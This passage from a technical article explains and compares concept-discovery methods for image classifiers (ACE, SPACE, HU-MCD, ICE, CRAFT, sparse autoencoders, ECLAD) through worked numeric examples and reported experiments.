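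The network only accepts images of a fixed size, so ACE crops each segment, fills the area around its outline with grey (117.5, the value that Inception-v3 treats as zero), and enlarges the result to the input size. This can change the segment's proportions as well as its size. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best with classifiers that tolerate both changes.

Each enlarged segment then goes through Inception-v3, and ACE records the activations in the layer "mixed_8". The researchers chose this layer as a compromise, because earlier layers were better at matching textures and colours and later ones were better at matching objects. The k-means algorithm then groups the segments into 25 clusters. It assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats both steps.

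ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments (14 per cent) remain. It also removes clusters that are rare in the class, such as patches of grass that all come from one photo of a police van. A cluster stays if it meets one of three conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the pictures.
- They come from more than a quarter of the pictures, and there are more segments than pictures.
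- There are more than twice as many segments as pictures.

With 50 pictures, the last two conditions require more than 50 and more than 100 segments. The paper's appendix describes the trimming before the conditions, but a cluster trimmed to 40 segments cannot meet either of these two. Either ACE counts the segments before trimming, or only the first condition has an effect.

Finally, ACE trains CAVs with the remaining segments as positive examples and random pictures as negative ones, and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. For the class "police van", the tyres and the police logo ranked high, while the asphalt was unimportant. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the SVM in this step with FastCAV and found that "stripes" remained an important concept for "lionfish".

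*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool, changes ACE's settings, using the earlier layer "mixed4c" and 10 clusters by default. Using fewer clusters might merge concepts that look like duplicates to people. In one class, for example, ACE separated wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces into three concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently.

### What ACE flattens

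The layer "mixed_8" outputs a map of 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 channels, which can be flattened into a vector of 81,920 numbers or pooled into one of 1,280. The ACE paper states that k-means uses the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between activations, but doesn't specify whether it receives the flattened or the pooled vector.

The instructions for the released code, *ACE*, also don't specify how the program turns a layer's activations into vectors for clustering. Users with their own network supply a function that returns those activations. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, state that ACE flattens the maps before k-means, but this is a second-hand description. Clustering and CAV training don't need the same vectors, so the program could instead average over positions for clustering and flatten only for the CAV.

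It is more certain that ACE flattens activations when it computes the CAV, because its code requires the TCAV library, which flattens the activations of convolutional layers. Anyone who reruns ACE should check how their copy prepares the vectors for clustering, because this can change which segments are grouped together.

For example, one segment might show a wheel with bodywork on its left, and another might be its mirror image. Suppose the activation map has two positions side by side, each with a wheel channel and a bodywork channel. The first segment has activations (1, 1) on the left and (1, 0) on the right, and the mirrored segment has the same pairs in the opposite order. The table compares both segments with a wheel that has no bodywork beside it.

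| Segment | Flattened vector | Distance from the original | Pooled vector | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| Mirrored | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| No bodywork | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

With flattened vectors, the original is closer to the wheel without bodywork than to its own mirror image, so k-means might put wheels from left-facing and right-facing vans into different clusters. In the example, pooling removes the difference between the original and its mirror image. In a real network, it might remove only part of that difference, because convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts but not to reflections, and a filter for an edge that slants left may not respond to one that slants right.

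Neither vector contains the wheel's position in the photo. If SLIC cuts out the same wheel from the bottom left of one photo and the middle of another, ACE gives the network the same enlarged picture both times. A flattened vector in ACE therefore describes the layout within a segment, whereas in TCAV it describes the layout of the whole image.

### Where the displayed location comes from

ACE can still show an analyst where the wheel was, because it records which pixels SLIC selected. The outline of those pixels is much sharper than a 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 concept map. ACE also greys out everything outside the segment, so the activations used for clustering can't depend on the rest of the photo, which is an advantage over a position's receptive field.

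However, the outline follows boundaries in colour and brightness, not the network's activations, and its size depends on the SLIC settings. For ResNet-50, *Visual Concept Connectome* (2024) reports that ACE's segments covered about 2 per cent of the image in each of four stages, although the receptive field grew about tenfold from the first stage to the last. The settings explain the constant size, since 145 segments that together cover the image three times average 3/145 of its area, or 2.1 per cent.

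The outline also doesn't show which pixels influenced the network's decision about the original photo. ACE uses the segment to learn a concept, but the TCAV score measures how sensitive the network's predictions for whole pictures of a class are to that concept.

When the CAV is flattened, its components correspond to positions in an enlarged segment, but the gradient's components correspond to positions in a full photo. Suppose an activation map has three positions from top to bottom and one channel for wheel hubs. The hub is in the middle of an enlarged wheel, so the CAV is (0, 1, 0). The wheels are at the bottom in photos of vans, so the gradient might be (0, 0, 0.5). The directional derivative is then 0, even though a stronger hub activation would raise the score for "van". A CAV with 1/3 at every position would give a derivative of about 0.17.

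A CAV trained on pooled activations would avoid this mismatch. Collecting pictures with wheels in more places wouldn't help, because ACE enlarges every wheel to fill the frame.

### Grey padding in the concept vector

ACE crops, pads and enlarges image segments, then compares them with complete random images. Posada-Moreno and colleagues call this comparison flawed because a classifier can partly separate the two sets by these alterations instead of by the concept.

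For example, one channel might respond to wheels and another to flat grey areas. If the enlarged wheels have average activations of (1, 1) and the random pictures have (0, 0), the CAV, computed as the difference of means, is (1, 1). With a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), the directional derivative is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so wheels appear to lower the class score. If the random pictures were also padded segments, their average would be (0, 1), the CAV would be (1, 0), and the derivative would be 0.3.

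Using random segments made in the same way as the concept segments can reduce the effect of padding on the CAV. It doesn't help with clustering, where k-means may still group segments by the shape of their grey padding.

### SPACE and the loss of scale

Enlarging segments also removes information about their size. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE grouped two car windows as the same concept, although one was twice as big as the other. Ignoring size is useful if the distance to the car doesn't matter, but in industrial inspection, where the camera is usually fixed, a small hole may be normal and a large one a defect.

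Posada-Moreno and colleagues designed SPACE for such cases. It cuts each picture into equal squares, ranks them by importance with a saliency map, and keeps the top 10 per cent. It then repeats each kept square as a tile to fill the input, rather than enlarging it. If a picture 210 pixels wide is divided into a 6 by 6 grid, each tile is 35 pixels wide, and a hole 5 pixels wide stays that size in all 36 copies.

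SPACE then flattens the activation map and reduces it to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. This removes some of the redundancy that tiling introduces. The OPTICS clustering method then groups the results without requiring the number of clusters in advance. The flattened vector can still reflect where a feature is within its tile, but not where the tile was in the original picture. For the TCAV test, SPACE also tiles random squares from other classes, so both sets of examples are altered in the same way.

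Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared SPACE with ACE on networks that detect cracks in concrete. In each of two example runs, SPACE found a single concept, which showed cracks and had a TCAV score of 1. Across three ACE runs, 80 per cent of the concepts showed ordinary concrete, over 48 per cent scored 0, and none scored above 0.61. Even among the concepts that showed cracks, most scored close to 0.

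For metal nuts, SPACE with squares from a 5 by 5 or 6 by 6 grid found a single concept, which matched the defect. ACE with all three segment sizes found ten concepts on average, about half of them meaningful. An analyst using ACE would have had more irrelevant concepts to sort through, but also more relevant ones to examine.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. SPACE also changed how segments are chosen, clustered and tested, and the researchers judged by eye whether a concept matched the defect. For both methods they used a dense layer near the output, which has no grid of positions, so the results provide no evidence about flattening a convolutional map. If only a linear step separates the dense layer from the class score, each CAV's score is exactly 0 or 1, which can exaggerate the difference between the methods.

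A third test, on metal castings from a factory, shows why the missing concepts matter. The defects were pinholes, and the network classified every test picture correctly. SPACE found pinholes among the two most important concepts in both runs, along with yellow lines at an edge and letters on the back of the part. None of the ACE concepts specifically showed pinholes, so an analyst could have concluded that the network relied only on the yellow lines and not on the defects. A domain expert then explained that the defective parts came from a different mould, so the lines and letters revealed the label.

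Tiling also creates artefacts, because opposite edges of a square rarely match and so leave seams between the tiles. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE if the images contain features that resemble these seams. The squares must also be large enough for the features of interest.

### Masking instead of padding

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, which leaves each segment at its original size and position instead of enlarging or tiling it. A mask hides the rest of the image from the network.

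Filling the hidden part with a colour would create false edges. For example, suppose a segment has the values 4, 4 and the hidden cells to its right are filled with 0, 0. A filter that subtracts each cell from its right neighbour gives 0, −4, 0. The −4 indicates an edge that exists only because of the filling.

HU-MCD uses a technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) that passes the mask through the network with the picture and discards activations that depend only on hidden areas. At the segment's border, it fills hidden cells with the average of their visible neighbours. In the example, the first hidden cell becomes 4, and the false edge disappears.

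Filling a segment's surroundings with values similar to its own can also remove real edges. If the segment follows the outline of a tyre exactly, this erases the tyre's shape. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore apply the mask after the first convolutional layer has processed the unmasked picture. In ResNet-50, whose first filters are 7 pixels wide, this preserves a narrow band of context around the segment. For masks that cover more than a quarter of the picture, they shrink the mask by the filter width so that a background segment doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

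If the segment stayed in place, its flattened vector would again depend on its position in the image. ACE prevents this by cropping. But HU-MCD calculates importance only in layers where all later operations are linear, and in those layers of ResNet-50, position doesn't affect the class score.

HU-MCD also replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on outlines drawn by people. To test the resulting concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people pictures with one highlighted region and asked which of five concepts from the same class it matched, allowing them to choose up to three or none. The researchers compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD, an earlier method that groups the vectors at single positions.

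| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated as recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.24% | 67.12% |
| ACE | 42.93% | 45.66% |
| MCD | 31.22% | 50.34% |

Participants matched ACE's concepts more accurately than MCD's. They recognized slightly fewer of ACE's concepts, but this difference was not statistically significant. Grobrügge and colleagues observed that MCD's concepts within a class were often very similar, so people could recognize them individually but struggled to tell them apart.

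The HU-MCD paper attributes the method's clearer concepts to SAM. However, HU-MCD changed both the segmentation and the masking, so the study can't separate their effects. SAM's training on human outlines also makes its segments more likely to look meaningful to people, whether or not the classifier uses the same divisions.

A second test therefore measured how hiding or revealing concepts in order of importance affected the classifier, using 500 pictures from ten classes. HU-MCD did better than ACE in both cases, and ACE's order was hardly better than random when revealing concepts. Part of the gap may come from the importance scores, since ACE ranks concepts by one TCAV score for the whole class, while HU-MCD calculates their relevance separately for each picture.

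### The cost of separate segments

ACE needs one network evaluation per segment. For 100 classes with 50 pictures each and 145 segments per picture, it needs 725,000 evaluations before the TCAV tests. A method that uses the vectors at single positions, such as ICE, needs only one evaluation per picture, or 5,000 in total.

SPACE reduces the number of passes by discarding unimportant squares first. With a 6 by 6 grid, it keeps about 4 of the 36 squares, and it needs one more pass over the picture for the saliency map. HU-MCD still processes segments individually, though it ignores those that cover less than 1 per cent of the picture. Its experiments used 400 pictures per class, so it could still require a lot of computation in total.

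### Evidence that segments make good explanations

A segment shows an analyst something recognizable, such as a wheel, with no coarse heat map to interpret. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with 30 people. Participants correctly identified the odd one out among six images 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts. They also judged four segments from one ACE concept more meaningful than four random segments from the same class 95.6 per cent of the time.

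Participants agreed less about what the concepts were. On average, 56 per cent described a concept with the most common word or a synonym. This helps explain why ACE did well here but much worse in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues. Spotting an odd image requires only that a concept's segments look alike, while matching a new region to one of five concepts also requires that the concepts differ clearly.

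Ghorbani and colleagues tested the importance of concepts by adding them to and removing them from 1,000 validation images. The five most important concepts alone recovered about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" also reports a test in which segments from each class's four most important concepts were placed at random on a blank picture. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these pictures correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent. For classes such as "zebra", the network evidently didn't need the segments' original location or arrangement, so ACE lost little by discarding them. The lower results for other classes could mean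 that arrangement matters there, or that four concepts don't cover enough of the object.

Segments can also reveal misleading cues that an analyst wouldn't have thought to test. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked.

ACE's segments are easier to interpret in some types of images than in others. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) applied ACE to networks that classify skin cancer from microscope images of tissue. ACE revealed several biases that they had deliberately introduced, but some of its concepts were less intuitive than those from everyday photographs.

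## Discovering concepts from the vectors at single positions

ACE runs every segment through the network separately. A single pass over the whole picture produces a vector of channel values for each position, and several methods look for concepts among these vectors instead. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) present one such method, ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation), as a modification of ACE.

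### One row per position

ICE arranges the activation maps of n images from one class into a table V with n × h × w rows and c columns. Each row is one position in one image, and each column is one channel. For 100 images and the last ResNet-50 map, V has 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. TCAV's flattening would arrange the same numbers in 100 rows and 100,352 columns.

Like *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues call this step flattening, although each position's channel values stay together in one row.

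ICE then chooses a number of concepts c′ and splits the table:

V = SP + U.

S has a row for every position and a column for every concept, and P has a row for every concept and a column for every channel. U is the residual, the part of the activations that the concepts don't reproduce. ICE uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to minimize the sum of the squared entries of U while keeping the entries of S and P non-negative. This constraint suits layers that set negative activations to zero.

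Each row of P is a channel vector, and it represents the same concept at every position of every image. Each column of S lists how much of one concept each position contains. Reshaping that column into the original spatial grid gives a concept map for each image. For a new image, ICE keeps P fixed and solves only for S.

For example, suppose a zebra picture has four positions and three channels, and the analyst asks for two concepts. NMF finds the channel vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), which the analyst names "coat" and "grass" after seeing where in the picture each one is strong.

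| Position | Activations | Coat | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Flank | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Legs | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Lawn | (0, 2, 6) | 0 | 2 |

The legs stand in the grass, so their activations are the sum of both channel vectors. The residual is zero. Doubling a channel vector and halving its column in S would give the same products, so the amounts of two concepts are not directly comparable. Apart from this scaling and the order of the concepts, the example has only one solution, while real tables usually have several.

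### Splitting the class score

ICE works best on the last map of a network like ResNet-50, where only average pooling and a linear layer follow. Let w hold the linear layer's weights for a class and b its offset. If sᵢⱼₖ is the amount of concept k at position (i, j), pₖ its channel vector and uᵢⱼ the residual there, then

aᵢⱼ = Σₖ sᵢⱼₖ pₖ + uᵢⱼ.

Averaging over positions and multiplying by w gives

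class score = b + Σₖ s̄ₖ (pₖ · w) + ū · w,

where s̄ₖ is the average amount of concept k and ū the average residual. Each concept contributes its average amount times a fixed importance, pₖ · w. TCAV would keep only the sign of this importance and score the concept 0 or 1. ICE keeps its size.

If the zebra weights are (2, 1, −1), the importance of coat is 5 and that of grass is −2. Their average amounts are 1 and 0.75, so they contribute 5 and −1.5. These contributions add up to exactly 3.5, the class score without the offset.

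The split also works at each position. After division by four, the number of positions, coat contributes 1.25, 2.5, 1.25 and 0, and grass contributes 0, 0, −0.5 and −1. Adding the contributions at each position gives a class activation map, an older kind of heat map that shows each position's share of the class score. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) decomposes class activation maps in the same way, and its concept contributions at each position average to the contributions for the whole image.

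The residual matters when the concepts fit a picture badly. Suppose every position of a new picture has the activations (9, 0, 11). The closest match is three units of coat and three of grass, or (6, 6, 9), which leaves a residual of (3, −6, 2). Coat contributes 15 to the network's score, grass −6 and the residual −2, for a total of 7. An explanation that listed only the concepts would add up to 9.

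In earlier layers the importance varies between images and positions, so Zhang and colleagues average the derivative over both. The split is then only an approximation, which is why they prefer the last map.

### How much the concepts leave out

To measure how discarding the residual affects classification, Zhang and colleagues replaced each activation map with its reconstruction SP and ran the remaining layers on it. They used one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another fine-tuned on CUB, a collection of pictures of 200 bird species. They compared NMF, k-means, and principal component analysis (PCA), learning between 5 and 50 concepts for every class, in steps of five.

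Fidelity was measured as the share of images that kept their predicted class and as the relative error in the class score. PCA did best on both measures. NMF came close, though the gap grew with the number of concepts. K-means did worst.

The zebra example shows why k-means loses so much. With two clusters, it groups the neck with the flank and the legs with the lawn. It represents the legs by the second cluster's centre, (1, 2, 4.5), although their activations are (2, 2, 3) and contain as much coat as grass. NMF can assign both concepts to the same position.

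With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the NMF or PCA reconstructions instead of the original maps lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the approximate model where exact explanations are essential, since the concepts would then fully explain its predictions. However, they learned the concepts separately for each class and tested classification with only the top five classes as candidates. Accuracy could fall further in ordinary use, with 1,000 candidate classes.

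### What people recognized

High fidelity does not guarantee that people can recognize a concept. In a second experiment, 157 people saw pictures with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five concepts of the same class. Random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. Each person saw concepts from only one method and one network. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation for each group.

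| Network and pictures | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 ± 9.2% | 66.3 ± 13.8% | 37.8 ± 5.9% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6 ± 18.6% | 44.8 ± 13.2% | 40.0 ± 8.6% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1 ± 8.4% | 78.6 ± 15.5% | 57.0 ± 11.6% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three rows, but better than k-means only for Inception-v3. According to the paper's text, k-means also beat PCA, but that difference was significant only for the two ResNet-50 networks, not for Inception-v3 (p = 0.754).

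PCA's weakness probably comes from directions that mix the presence of one concept with the absence of another. In the zebra example, the first PCA direction is about (−0.46, 0.07, 0.89), which contrasts grass with coat. An intermediate value along it could mean that a position contains both or neither.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participants who saw PCA's concepts were right only half as often as those who saw NMF's, but they didn't seem to notice. They reported slightly higher confidence, 78.3 per cent compared with 77.7 per cent for NMF. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent, which probably raised the averages most for the hardest concepts.

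Zhang and colleagues used k-means as their "ACE" baseline, but they ran it on positions of the activation map, assuming that clustering ACE's segments would give similar vectors. Their results therefore compare three ways of summarizing positions and provide no evidence on whether positions or segments make better concepts.

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) keeps ICE's concepts but replaces its linear formula with a decision tree, and reports that people found the result easier to interpret. In the last feature map, the linear formula already matches the network's calculation exactly, apart from the residual, so a tree can make the explanation more readable but can't bring it closer to that calculation.

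### Which vectors go into the table

NMF minimizes the total squared error over all rows, so a concept's chance of being found depends on how many rows contain it. Suppose the channel vectors for grass and a logo have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In every picture, grass has strength 1 at 30 positions and the logo has strength 5 at one other position. Leaving out the grass adds 30 × 1² = 30 to the squared error per picture, while leaving out the logo adds 5² = 25, so NMF keeps the grass if it is limited to one concept.

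An analyst can change this by choosing which rows to include. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) samples ten positions from each ImageNet picture, with probability proportional to activation strength. In the example, this would raise the logo's share of the rows from about 3 per cent (1 in 31) to 14 per cent (5 in 35). Gorton did this to reduce computation, because most positions show weakly activated areas such as backgrounds. But it also makes the method less likely to find a background that the classifier relies on.

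*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses random rectangular crops instead of single positions. It enlarges each crop to the input size, runs it through the network, averages its activation map over positions and applies NMF to the pooled vectors. The crops need no grey padding, and classifiers are often trained on crops. As in ACE, however, every crop requires another pass through the network.

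Pooling also leaves CRAFT's factorization without concept maps. To locate a concept, Fel and colleagues differentiate through the NMF step to calculate how the concept's amount changes with the pixels, then apply an ordinary saliency method. When a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut "shovel", the maps highlighted "dirt" and "ski pants", two concepts common in pictures of people shovelling.

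These maps helped people predict a classifier's decisions. Fel and colleagues scored each method by dividing participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations. In a task with huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 with maps and 1.38 without, compared with 1.15 for ACE and 1.34 for the best saliency method. For leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and ACE 1.05. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78, so people did worse with either method than with no explanation.

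*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, clusters both single positions and segments. It first clusters the activation vectors at the positions within each image, so the network's activations determine the borders of the segments. It then blacks out everything outside a segment, enlarges the segment, runs it through the network again, pools the resulting activations and clusters the pooled vectors across images. As in ACE, this second pass removes the surrounding context, but VCC's segments grow with the receptive field from layer to layer.

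### What makes a direction a concept

ICE and CRAFT look for directions that reconstruct the activations. A direction can help with that even if the class score hardly depends on it, so both methods must measure importance separately. CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, then calculates the share of the resulting variation in the class score that involves each concept, alone or through interactions with others. This share is called the total Sobol index. If the score were the product of two random multipliers, one for "wheel" and one for "hood", each concept's index would be 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both count the interaction. Removing concepts in order of their total Sobol indices changed the network's output faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

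Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, instead learn directions from which the network's predictions can be recovered. Each of their m concepts is one channel vector. The method compares it with the activations at every position, sets weak matches to zero and passes all the matches to a small network, which tries to rebuild the complete activation map. The original network then classifies the rebuilt map. The resulting completeness score is

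(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance).

For example, if the original network is 90 per cent accurate, predictions from the concepts are 70 per cent accurate and chance is 10 per cent, the completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. ConceptSHAP, the method's importance score, is the average increase in completeness when a concept is added to each possible combination of the other concepts.

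Yeh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic pictures with up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. People who looked at the discovered concepts correctly identified all five shapes. The average was 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means, and 3.0 with ACE using square patches or 2.8 using its usual segments. Only eight people tested each method. The labels depended on which shapes were present, regardless of position, so the test suits methods that learn one vector for all positions.

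A third criterion is sparsity. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) assumes that an image patch usually shows only one or a few of the many possible concepts. The method looks for as many directions as there are channels, all at right angles to each other, and gives each one a threshold. It rotates the directions until the vectors at most positions exceed the thresholds of only a few of them.

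In *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens extend the original method by also using the network's predictions to choose directions. They subtract every detected concept from the activations and favour directions whose removal leaves the network as uncertain as possible. They score each direction by comparing the regions where it exceeds its threshold with hand-drawn concept masks, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, this ratio averaged 0.07 for the network's own 512 channels, 0.12 for the original method and 0.14 for the extended one (the published totals divided by 512). The directions detect concepts better than the channels do, but most still match their labels poorly.

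Directions at right angles can't outnumber the channels. Sparse autoencoders remove this limit. They are small networks that rebuild each activation vector from a few units, chosen from a much larger set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of unit i, dᵢ is its channel vector and b is a constant vector. The strengths are non-negative, as in NMF, but the channel vectors can have negative entries. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) points out that each unit works like a linear classifier that gives a positive result above a threshold, which makes it very similar to the detectors in a rotated basis.

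Gorton trained sparse autoencoders with two to eight times as many units as inputs on early layers of InceptionV1. Some of the learned units detect curves at orientations that no single channel covers. The autoencoders also split a channel that responded to two differently oriented curves into two detectors, though a third unit still responded to both. This third unit became weaker when Gorton required more sparsity, which suggests that it was partly an artefact. Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how often such improvements occur.

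Newer evidence on using single positions to detect concepts is mixed. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tests units of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, a transformer. Using the most strongly activated patches detected labelled concepts in images about as well as averaging over all patches. On text, the strongest activations worked better than the averages. These results may not apply to convolutional maps, because a transformer's patches exchange information throughout the network.

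### Textures, parts and arrangements

ICE treats all rows alike, so if the positions were shuffled differently in every image, NMF would still find the same channel vectors, with their maps shuffled to match. Shuffling doesn't affect flattened TCAV either, but only if the positions are shuffled the same way in every image.

Treating the vector at each position as a separate sample favours patterns that recur, such as textures and object parts. A wheel contributes to the same channel vector whether it is on the left or the right, and a texture contributes many rows from a single picture. When Yeh and colleagues applied their method to photographs of 50 kinds of animals, one concept showed grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another showed an oval head with large, round black eyes.

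How far textures dominate depends on the network and the criterion. Doumanoglou and colleagues counted detectors in a ResNet-50 trained to recognize actions in videos. Under the sparsity criterion alone, 665 detectors matched textures and 140 matched actions. When the link to the network's predictions was added, 37 matched textures and 1,082 matched actions. In the ResNet-18 trained on scenes, sparsity alone gave 28 texture detectors and 248 object detectors. The ResNet-50's 1,082 action detectors covered only 120 different actions, so the number of directions can far exceed the number of concepts.

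A channel vector can represent an object, a scene or an action only if the network has combined the necessary parts within one position's receptive field. Otherwise, ICE describes the object as several part concepts. In an early layer, for example, a wheel may appear only as arcs and spokes.

Grouping positions first produces broader concepts. Kowal and colleagues found up to about 20 concepts per class in the middle layers of three networks, but only about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. For "tow truck", one concept in the last layer of VGG-16 showed the trucks and another combined roads, trees, people and the cars being towed. ICE can produce ten or more concepts per class at the same depth, because the analyst chooses the number and each position can contain several concepts. Neither number is a direct count of the concepts the network has learned.

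Concept maps show how concepts are arranged in an image, although the individual channel vectors do not. An upright landscape and an inverted one have the same average amounts of "sky" and "grass", but different maps. ICE averages the maps when it calculates contributions. This is harmless in the last layer, but in an earlier layer it could hide an arrangement that matters to the class. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues can take arrangement into account, because their small network receives the matches from every position separately. "Sky" and "grass" could therefore form a complete set for a class that depends on sky above grass, although neither concept represents that arrangement.

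In ICE, P has one weight per channel and none for position, so ICE does not separate grass at the top of a picture from grass at the bottom by position alone. Fel and colleagues object that ICE would treat the two as different concepts, but their objection would apply to a factorization of flattened vectors. ICE can still separate the two if their channel values differ, for instance because nearby grass looks coarser than distant grass.

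The channels can also encode position. Bozoukov (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the ten most strongly activated positions of each picture in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. Some units seemed to respond only to animals on the left, and others only to animals on the right.

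## ECLAD's pixel descriptors and the comparison with ACE

Methods that group single positions usually work in one layer, so their concept maps are only as fine as that layer's grid. Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe's *ECLAD* (2022) instead describes every pixel of the image with a vector built from activations in several layers. This vector is called a local aggregated descriptor (LAD), and ECLAD stands for Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors. The paper also compares ECLAD with ACE and with the method of Yeh and colleagues, which it calls ConceptSHAP after that method's importance score.

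### One vector per pixel

The analyst first chooses a set of layers, l₁ to lₙ. Write f_l(x) for the activation map that layer l outputs for image x. ECLAD enlarges each map to the height and width of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new cell with a weighted average of the nearest original ones. If U stands for this enlargement, stacking the channels of all the enlarged maps gives

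d(x) = [U(f_l₁(x)), …, U(f_lₙ(x))].

The LAD of pixel (a, b) is the part of d(x) at that pixel, with one number for every channel of every chosen layer.

VGG16, for example, has five blocks of convolutional layers, each ending in a pooling step that halves the height and width. The table gives the sizes after each pooling step for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Block | Positions | Channels | Pixels per position |
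|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 4 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 128 | 16 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 256 | 64 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 256 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 1,024 |

The channels add up to 1,472, so the image yields 224 × 224 = 50,176 LADs of 1,472 numbers each. In 32-bit form, these 74 million numbers take up about 295 MB. The five original maps contain only 1.5 million numbers, so enlarging them takes 48 times as much memory without adding any information. Posada-Moreno and colleagues used four layers per network in their experiments and left out VGG16's first block, which shortens each LAD to 1,408 numbers.

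### Clustering in batches

ECLAD looks for concepts by clustering the LADs of all images and classes together. For 400 images, the LADs from all five blocks would need about 118 GB, too much for most computers to hold at once. ECLAD therefore uses mini-batch k-means, which needs only one batch in memory at a time. The experiments used batches of two images, or 100,352 LADs. (This happens to equal the length of a flattened ResNet-50 map, but here it counts vectors, not entries.)

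Mini-batch k-means updates each centre after every batch, as a running average of the LADs assigned to it so far. If a centre has the value 2 in one channel after 30 LADs, and 10 new ones average 6, it moves to (30 × 2 + 10 × 6)/40 = 3. The final centres γ₁, γ₂, … are the concepts, and each has a mask in every image:

mⱼ(a, b) = 1 if γⱼ is the centre nearest to the LAD of pixel (a, b), and 0 otherwise.

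ECLAD displays a concept by darkening the pixels outside the concept's mask to a fraction λ of their brightness. It needs only one pass of a new image through the network to produce masks for all concepts.

ECLAD assigns each pixel to exactly one concept, whereas ICE can find both coat and grass at the position of a zebra's legs. ECLAD also has no "none of these" option, so it assigns an existing concept even to an object unlike anything in the original images.

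### Importance from pixel sensitivities

ECLAD enlarges and joins the gradients in the same way as the activations. If gₖ(a, b) contains the gradients of the score for class k at one pixel, the pixel's sensitivity is

sₖ(a, b) = gₖ(a, b) · d(a, b).

The centre γⱼ does not appear in this formula, so the concept only determines which pixels to average. TCAV measures how the class score would change if the activations moved towards the concept, while ECLAD multiplies the gradient by the existing activations.

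For concept j and class k, ECLAD averages the sensitivities over the concept's pixels in images of class k and subtracts the same average for all other images. The result is the contrastive sensitivity CSⱼₖ. The relative importance of the concept is

RIⱼ = CSⱼₖ / (largest |CS| of any concept and class),

where k is the class for which |CSⱼₖ| is largest.

Suppose a network distinguishes pictures of the letter A from pictures of the letter B, and every picture also contains a plus sign. If the pixels of the A have an average sensitivity of 0.8 towards class A and occur in no other class, their contrastive sensitivity is 0.8. If the pixels of the plus sign have an average sensitivity of 0.3 in both classes, their contrastive sensitivity is 0. Because of the subtraction, a feature that raises the score equally in every picture does not count as evidence for the class.

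The score does not take a concept's size into account. If the A covers 1,000 pixels with an average sensitivity of 0.8, its sensitivities add up to 800. A background of 40,000 pixels with an average sensitivity of 0.05 adds up to 2,000. ECLAD would still rank the letter far above the background, because the letter's average is 16 times as high.

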